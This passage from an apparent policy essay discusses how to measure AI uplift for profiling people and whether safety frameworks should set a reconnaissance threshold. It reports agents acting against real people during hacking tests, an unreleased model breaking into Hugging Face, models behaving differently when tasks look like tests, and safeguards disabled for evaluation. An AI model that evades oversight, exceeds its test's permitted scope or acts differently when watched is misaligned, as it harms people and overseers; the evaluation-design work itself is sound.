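*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring uplift by comparing AI agents with human experts. Both were given the names and main affiliations of 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had consented. The experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15.4 facts on average, all of them correct. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took 21 minutes, cost less than $3 and found about 96 facts, of which 93% were correct. In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked what an agent had found about them and confirmed 92% of it.

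The agent clearly found more, but it is hard to tell how much that would help an attacker. Many of the facts were about people's achievements and online accounts. The experts might have found more in an hour. An attacker would also work with the agent, which none of the experts did.

### Choosing the attacker, the data and the ordinary tools

The evaluator should first decide which type of attacker to simulate. Students with no training could stand in for novices, a small team of fraud investigators for a criminal group, and former intelligence analysts for a state intelligence unit. A trial with students alone would provide little evidence of what a state gains.

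The data a test should provide depends on the attacker it simulates. A novice might start with a name and the public web, a criminal group would add breach data, and a state might also have travel and phone records. An evaluator shouldn't hand out real stolen files but can build mock ones, for instance by mixing volunteers' old addresses into thousands of invented customer records. The format also matters, because if all the files are tidy tables, ordinary software can do most of the matching and the model will look less useful than it would with stolen emails.

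The comparison group needs the best tools this attacker would have without the model, including people-search sites, data brokers and reverse image search. If its members have only a search engine, the trial's estimate of what the model adds will include finding an address that a broker sells for a few dollars.

Search engines now include language models, which makes "without the model" hard to define. Two biology trials blocked AI summaries or told participants to avoid them. This gives a clean comparison with the internet of a few years ago, but few attackers still limit themselves to search without AI. A developer assessing a new model would also want a comparison group using the best open-weight model, since attackers can already download it.

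Results are easy to misread because "uplift" has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a paper from the research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses it for the change in a person's capacity to cause harm, which is the sense that matters here.

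### What counts as a usable profile

If an evaluator scores a profile by counting correct facts, a model can raise its score by adding trivial ones. Ninety correct facts about Ruth Tarrow's school prizes are less useful to a blackmailer than her job, her debt and her Tuesday race. The evaluator should therefore decide before the trial what a profile must contain. For example, the evaluator could require it to describe the right person, give a current address and say correctly what that person has access to, with no important detail that belongs to somebody else.

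The volunteers have to check the profiles, because often only they know the truth. Independent raters who don't know which group wrote a profile can judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Raters can agree quite well on such questions. In a hacking trial reported in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts separately rated the severity of 128 security findings and agreed on 115.

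An accurate profile may still be useless, so it helps to test it on a harmless task. Chen and colleagues used their agent's findings to write job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles, then asked the volunteers to choose blindly between these and versions based on less information. The agent's versions got 70% to 80% of the votes when compared with those from the same model with ordinary search and reasoning. Casoria and Romano avoided manipulating anyone by giving people a 12-question survey about how they would behave in various situations, though, as with the phishing surveys, people may not do what they say they would.

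### Running a controlled trial

Yu and colleagues' trial is a useful template. They sorted 40 people into 20 pairs with similar hacking experience, then chose at random which member of each pair could use a model. Everyone had eight hours to test a copy of the same network. Participants with the model averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it.

The medians were further apart, at 14 and 2, because a few people did very well without the model, including the person with the highest score in the trial. Comparing one person with the model and one without could therefore give almost any result.

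The trial also tested the model alone. It made 22 findings, more than the average person in either group, but never got into the internal part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model got in, as did three of the 20 without it. A reconnaissance trial should also test the model alone, because it may do better or worse with a person in charge.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on computer-based biology problems for up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

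Uplift was much smaller in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those with the internet alone. An analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Reconnaissance takes place mostly on a computer, so its uplift may be closer to that in the computer-based trial.

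The laboratory trial was also too hard to be very informative. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A small pilot can show whether the targets are too obscure for anyone to find or so exposed that everyone will find them.

Researchers disagree about how much statistical proof to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, which is stricter than most sciences require. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for these studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards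 needs a number, but screen recordings would help explain it, for example by showing whether the model or its user spotted the greyhound's name.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 20 targets, either real people who have agreed to take part or fictional people created by the evaluator. Two equally skilled teams get eight hours each, one with ordinary tools and the other with the same tools plus a model. The results below are invented.

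| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct profiles | 3 | 12 |
| Wrong profiles | 1 | 4 |
| Targets with no profile | 16 | 4 |
| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Time per correct profile | 2 h 40 min | 40 min |

The model quadruples output and leaves precision unchanged, so the uplift is in scale. A real trial would need many more teams to establish this, because three correct profiles out of four are compatible with a true precision of anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

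The evaluator could also let the team without the model keep working. If the team reached 12 correct profiles after another 24 hours, the model would mainly have saved time. If the team got stuck at five, the model would also have added depth, because it found people the team could not.

The wrong profiles matter even though their share hasn't changed, because with the model, four people instead of one may face a threat or a visit meant for someone else. Models do tend to name someone when they are wrong. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right name appeared in the search results but the model settled on a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

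Wrong profiles also waste the attacker's time. If following up each profile takes two hours, the team without the model spends 16 hours in total for three successes, or 5 hours 20 minutes each. The team with the model spends 40 hours for 12 successes, or 3 hours 20 minutes each, so its advantage falls from fourfold to 1.6-fold. A trial that stops when the profiles are finished would not measure this drop.

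### How such tests can mislead

A model may recognise a target from its training data, which would make it look better at investigating than it is. The simplest check is to ask the model about each target with web search turned off. When Chen and colleagues did this, the models produced almost no correct facts about the conference authors, so memory can't explain the agent's success in investigating them.

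Wen and Li found that the model sometimes searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. When they repeated the tests without search, two models still got about 80% of these cases right, but only 18% to 25% of the cases where the name had first appeared in a search result. An evaluator should report recognised targets separately instead of discarding them, because a model's memory of a well-known person is also useful to an attacker.

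A model can't have memorised invented targets, but they can be unrealistic. Thirty people tried to tell Wen and Li's artificial interviews from real ones and were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. The interviews therefore read naturally, but they aren't necessarily as hard to deanonymise as real ones. Invented people also tend to lack complications such as namesakes or an old address that many websites still list. Lermen and colleagues thought it unclear how to build realistic artificial data for deanonymisation. Even a test on real volunteers will overstate precision if everyone on the list can be found but most of an attacker's targets can't.

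Refusals can look like inability. In Chen and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its own research mode but only 3% of requests when it ran inside their agent. In Wen and Li's tests, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro both named nobody when instructed to protect privacy. Scoring both models at zero would hide the fact that Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right person in its search results for 62% of the interviews, compared with 18% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

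Testers can separate a model's ability from its willingness by turning safeguards off, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does when testing hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, and cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Ideally, a reconnaissance trial should report results with safeguards on and off.

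A poor agent set-up can hide a model's ability even when the model cooperates. In tests by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 4% of the facts Gemini 2.5 Pro produced with ordinary search and reasoning were correct, compared with 93% when it ran in their purpose-built agent. Evaluators who tested only the first set-up would have concluded that the model was useless for profiling.

Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, for example when the target's entire online presence is five pages created last month. The model might then help because no real person appears to be at risk, or refuse because its safety appears to be under test. Using both real volunteers and invented people as targets, and comparing how the model treats them, would help detect this.

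The results of even a well-run trial go out of date as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that models had often given wrong advice, though newer models did better. Testers need to keep the model fixed during a trial, then repeat the trial when a much stronger model appears.

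### Consent, bystanders and publication

Volunteers can agree to be profiled, but a search may also reveal facts about relatives and colleagues who haven't agreed. A search for a volunteer's address, for example, may turn up her sister's illness. In the European Union, data protection law covers information about identifiable people even when it is already public, and it is stricter about subjects such as health and political opinions. Researchers therefore need a lawful reason to collect this information, and they should delete what they learn about bystanders.

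Public self-disclosure is a weaker basis for such tests than consent. AgentDoxx studied people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and a university ethics board approved the study as exempt. But someone who answers strangers' questions on a forum hasn't necessarily agreed to help test tools for identifying people. Chen and colleagues' volunteers at least benefited from taking part, because the researchers helped them ask websites to remove information, and some of it was removed.

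Models can also lead people to exceed a test's agreed limits. In Yu and colleagues' trial, 15 of the 20 people with the model went outside the systems they had permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The equivalent in reconnaissance might be profiling a volunteer's neighbour or trying a leaked password.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which agents used their internet access to act against real people in a small number of runs. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its testing after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. Running a reconnaissance test on a saved copy of the web would stop an agent from contacting anyone, but it would leave out the live broker searches that a real attacker can buy.

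Publishing everything would let others repeat a trial but would also give attackers a working tool. Lermen and colleagues released neither their code nor their processed data. Wen and Li also withheld their artificial interviews and the answers, and are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests under controlled access. Hong and colleagues had an outside board assess the risks and authorise publication, although two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. For reconnaissance, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the trial plan, the scoring rules and the number of right and wrong profiles in each group, while keeping the agent and the profiles private.

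## Whether reconnaissance should have its own threshold

An AI developer could run a controlled trial to measure how much its model adds to reconnaissance, but none of the leading developers has committed to acting on the result. They have made such commitments for biological weapons in their safety frameworks, which are public documents that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security against theft of the model.

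### What the frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and lists the threats they cover. The list does not include profiling, targeting or surveillance. The most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. A few companies also include harms short of catastrophe. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists large-scale unlawful discrimination, and the AI developer Cohere lists child sexual exploitation.

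Three of the largest developers have since updated their frameworks or added new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI sets out its own commitments in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

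| Framework | Risks covered | Closest it comes to reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research and misaligned AI | Help with preparing a cyberattack |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | Social engineering by a model that works without human direction (under study, with no threshold) |
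| OpenAI, Governance | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Extortion by a model acting on its own |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | None (other concerns fall under its usage policy) |

Nothing in the last column would require a developer to test how well its model builds profiles. Researching a company's staff could count as preparing a cyberattack, but Google's threshold concerns high-impact attacks. OpenAI mentions social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) only as a step a model might have to take while carrying out an attack by itself. Extortion comes under loss of control, which wouldn't cover a criminal who uses a model to extort people.

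Anthropic's omission is the most surprising, because it is the company that published tests of finding and locating people, two months after version 3.4 of its policy took effect. The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has no threshold for hacking either, although METR lists cyber operations among the threats covered by the 2025 version.

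Measure 4.1 of the EU code, which METR quotes, commits companies that sign the code to define measurable levels for every systemic risk they identify, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. A company that identified mass profiling as a systemic risk would therefore have to define how much profiling ability is too much. OpenAI identifies four risks in the framework it uses for the code, and profiling isn't one of them.

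OpenAI's own commitments may soon change. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement.

### How developers choose which risks to track

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that justify including a risk. The model must add substantially to existing tools such as search engines, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI uses five similar criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

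Harm from reconnaissance is plausible, since people have already used models to build profiles for extortion, recruitment and surveillance. It is also partly measurable, because testers can count correct profiles and time each one. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a correct profile doesn't indicate how many people its user will hurt.

Whether the harm is new depends on the attacker. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it could not have been achieved at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with tools like those available in 2021. The gunman who bought a Florida judge's address for $1.95 in 2013 did not need an AI model. But matching 45% of LinkedIn profiles to pseudonymous forum accounts, as Lermen and colleagues did, would probably have taken many investigators.

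Severity is the weakest part of the case for giving reconnaissance its own threshold. In one framework, OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Criminals who extorted $2,000 from each of a million people would take $2 billion, and they would need 50 million victims to reach even $100 billion. The bar in OpenAI's other framework is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Half a million victims would be enough to meet it, but only if the separate threats count as one incident.

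These definitions also leave out much of what people fear from surveillance. If a government used profiles to jail 5,000 dissidents without killing or gravely injuring them, the economic damage would be small. The definitions wouldn't count those prisoners, or the far larger number of people who stopped criticising the government. The Forum's wording is looser, since "severe harm to many people" could include imprisonment. Anthropic's "destabilization" might cover a state that made opposition impossible, but it wouldn't cover ten thousand separate cases of stalking.

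Reconnaissance only partly meets the final criterion. An informant whose name has been exposed can't become anonymous again, and people can't change who their relatives are the way they can change a password. But surveillance often builds up over months, so a developer has some time to notice it.

OpenAI has already removed a comparable risk, persuasion, from its framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The company used to test how well its models could persuade people, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had reached "medium" risk by April 2025. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through rules for users and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole split AI safety experts. Google, by contrast, has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A developer's definition of severe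 harm can therefore determine whether a capability gets its own threshold, regardless of how well its models score on tests.

### A separate threshold

A separate threshold would commit a developer to testing for reconnaissance before release and to acting on the result. Existing tests would miss much of this ability, because someone can profile priests or recruit informants without hacking anything. A threshold can also lead a company to spend more on safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, which adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI introduced this requirement after its Astra model neared the highest cyber threshold and an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The monitoring is designed to detect dangerous behaviour by the models,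 so it wouldn't catch a user compiling dossiers, but it shows how much a company will spend on a risk it tracks.

But the dangerous skill is ordinary reading and research. A reporter tracing the owner of a shell company, a lawyer looking for a witness and a woman searching for her birth mother all do what Ruth Tarrow's profiler did. Some of the most valuable work uses stolen or leaked files. Forbidden Stories described S2T's surveillance product from leaked Colombian military documents, and a model that refused to read such files would have been no help. Broad restrictions can also make models worse at honest work, as Ko and colleagues found with their privacy instruction.

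Supporters can reply that reaching a threshold doesn't require removing the skill. Biological knowledge is also useful and dangerous, and Anthropic filters some requests for it while exempting trusted users. A newspaper could apply for a similar exemption.

That reply is only partly convincing. Few scientists need help with dangerous pathogens, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them, whereas almost anyone may have a good reason to look somebody up. A freelance journalist in an authoritarian country may not want to register with an American company. Applying the strictest safeguards to bulk work, such as filling in the same template for 500 people, would be more practical. This would not affect most reporters and families, but would also miss a stalker with one victim.

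### The problem of open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken the case for any safeguard that a single company applies. Suppose a closed model can identify 45% of an attacker's targets and an open one 35% (both figures are invented). Even if the closed model's safeguards worked perfectly, the attacker could switch to the open one and identify only 22% fewer targets.

Developers already take other companies' models into account. In deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so and remain more protective than that company. Under either rule, a model could reach a reconnaissance threshold and need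 few extra safeguards because Kimi K3 is already available.

However, Anthropic's account-linking test suggests that the gap is larger for people who hide carefully. If the closed model could identify 30% of them and the open one 10%, blocking the closed model would protect two-thirds of those it would have exposed. Many operators also used Claude in 2026 even though open models were available, which allowed Anthropic to detect them. But strict refusals could push these operators towards models that nobody monitors. A developer might sometimes protect more people by watching an account, investigating it and warning the targets than by blocking its first suspicious request.

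The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader danger it calls "risk creep". If each company judges its model only against those already available, every release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. It also wants more research into making open-weight models safer, but has no solution to offer.

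### Part of the cyber threshold

A developer could add reconnaissance to its hacking tests instead of creating a new category. The NCSC already treats it as the first stage of a cyberattack, and the extortionist of summer 2025 used the same model to break in and to read what he stole. OpenAI sets its "High" cyber threshold at models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. If choosing whom to phish is such a bottleneck, the threshold arguably already covers it.

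But the two abilities can develop at very different times. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not do this, yet it had found the affair in the Enron emails more than a year earlier. Safeguards introduced only once a model has exceptional hacking ability would therefore come too late for profiling, and they would look for malicious code rather than suspicious requests to summarize someone's messages.

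Developers could fix the timing by giving reconnaissance its own test and level within the cyber category. This would work well for phishing and extortion with stolen files, but poorly for the dossiers on religious leaders, because Anthropic describes no hacking in that case and a team that studies cyberattacks may not know much about political persecution.

### A lower tier for smaller harms

Google's latest framework offers a better fit because it introduces Tracked Capability Levels, which cover risks that are significant but may appear at a lower ability level than its main thresholds. The level for weapons, for example, covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google has set such levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misaligned AI, but it may add others.

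Using this tier doesn't require settling whether profiling could cause a catastrophe. Google must assess the remaining risk before publicly releasing a model that reaches the tier, but it doesn't need the formal safety case that its main thresholds require. Because the assessment considers past misuse, the surveillance operations of 2026 would be a reason for stronger safeguards.

Companies could use a lower tier to set aside problems that are awkward to deal with. In OpenAI's nearest equivalent, which it calls Research Categories, the company promises to study the threats, develop better tests and publish summaries "where feasible". A company could do all of that for years without changing how it releases a model. Google's version is stronger because it requires an assessment before release, but Google decides what level of risk is acceptable. If Google published the test results, outsiders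 could at least challenge that decision.

On present evidence, this is the most defensible place for reconnaissance. The harm is real and models' skill at it can be measured, but nobody has shown that it meets the definitions of catastrophe used for the main thresholds. If a trial showed that untrained people could find informants in hiding with a model's help, that would be a strong reason to move it up.

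### Usage rules and account monitoring

Developers rely mostly on usage rules, which can take a person's purpose into account. A capability test gives the same result whether the user is a biographer or a secret policeman, while someone reviewing an account can see that its owner has asked for the weaknesses of 300 dissidents. OpenAI similarly argues that monitoring after release is often better suited to the problem of manipulation than testing beforehand.

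But monitoring often works too late. Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, for example, but the surveillance system kept running. A company can also change its usage rules or its monitoring without disclosing how many people it failed to protect. Anthropic mentions new classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests, but the only example it explains concerns weapons. It accepts that the classifiers will make mistakes and argues that an imperfect safeguard is better than none.

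Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To detect profiling, a developer has to inspect what journalists and lawyers ask its model, and any records it keeps will reveal whom they are investigating. A government could demand those records, or a hacker could steal them. Automated checks that keep only the few flagged conversations would reduce this danger, but those conversations would probably include some of the most sensitive honest work.

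Usage rules and thresholds can work together. The monitoring team would learn from a pre-release test what a new model can do, for instance that it can now link accounts by writing style, and could then look for that kind of request.

### Restricting the data

Limits on data have an advantage over every safeguard on a model because they also affect people who use open-weight models. These limits could include the address-removal laws that followed attacks on judges, restrictions on what data brokers may sell, and limits on how quickly anyone can download a platform's posts.

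A sceptic would point out that much of the data has already leaked. Nobody can take back the OPM files or the breach data in the French hacktivist's search engine, and thieves ignore rules about selling data. Restricting public records also makes reporting harder, and American courts have disagreed about whether such restrictions violate free speech.

But some data soon go out of date. If 15% of people move each year (an invented rate), only about half the addresses in a stolen file are still correct after four years. Fresh location data is much more useful to someone who wants to find a person tonight, so cutting off the supply would help even if every old file stayed in circulation. It would help less against blackmail, because secrets stay useful to a blackmailer for longer.

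### When the customer is a government

Misuse thresholds are designed for misuse by outsiders. Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's abilities to cause harm. States appear in the frameworks mainly as possible attackers or thieves, so a threshold wouldn't obviously apply to an army or police force that had signed a contract.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger national security.

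Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

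Both rulings concern how the government treated a supplier, so they don't settle whether it may use AI to profile Americans in bulk. But they suggest that a developer may face serious consequences for insisting on limits. The government has a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army can't depend on software that its maker might alter during an operation. Anthropic can answer that the law hasn't kept up with agencies that buy personal data in bulk and now have software to read it.

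Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal will protect people only if the government can't get a capable model elsewhere. Legislation would be more reliable. Anthropic calls on democracies to check that their laws still work when mass surveillance no longer requires so much expert labour. A legislature could require a court order before an agency combines purchased records into a profile of a citizen, whichever model the agency uses. Such a law would also need independent inspection, because an agency could otherwise remove the court-order step from its software, as the consultant in Mali had Claude do.

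International agreement will be harder to reach than it was for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum thinks frameworks work especially well for risks that most countries recognise. Few governments would defend a customer who wanted to spread a plague, but almost all conduct surveillance, and many consider their opponents legitimate targets.

### A sample threshold

A threshold should describe what someone can achieve with the model, not general skills such as reading and searching. One version for a lower tier might be:

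> A model reaches this level if one person with no training in investigation can use it to build correct profiles of at least 200 out of 1,000 test subjects within 40 hours. The person has access to public records and a mock file of stolen data. The total must also be at least five times what similar people achieve with the best tools that don't include a language model.

The developer would run this as a controlled trial, counting a profile as correct only if it has the right person, address and access, and no important detail about anyone else. Suppose the comparison group averages 50 correct profiles. A model would then need 250 to reach the threshold. Three invented models might score as follows.

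| Model | Correct profiles | Wrong profiles | Multiple of comparison group | Reaches the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 30 | 4.4 | No |
| B | 300 | 50 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 400 | 300 | 8 | Yes |

Model C reaches the level even though 43% of its profiles are wrong. Its inaccuracy should not exempt it, because a police force might act on all 700 profiles and harm 300 people whom Model C had confused with somebody else. The developer should publish the number of wrong profiles next to the number of correct ones.

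The choice of comparison matters even more. If people using the best open-weight model produced 240 correct profiles, people using Model B would produce only 1.25 times as many, far short of a fivefold increase. Each new open model would raise the baseline again, which is how risk creep happens. The sample therefore compares models against a fixed set of older tools. The developer could still consider open-weight models later, when deciding which safeguards are worthwhile.

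For Model B, those safeguards might include checking the identity of customers who research people in bulk and reviewing whole accounts for signs of mass profiling. The reviews would have to cover requests for software, or they would miss another consultant building a system like Mali's. The ordinary usage rules would still apply to individual searches.

Current models may already reach this level. The agent that Chen and colleagues tested cost less than $3 per person, so it could attempt all 1,000 subjects for under $3,000, although nobody has checked how many of its profiles would meet this definition. A developer would therefore also need a higher level that its models had not yet reached. That level could also require 200 correct profiles, but of people who had spent months trying not to be found, such as informants and women fleeing violent husbands.
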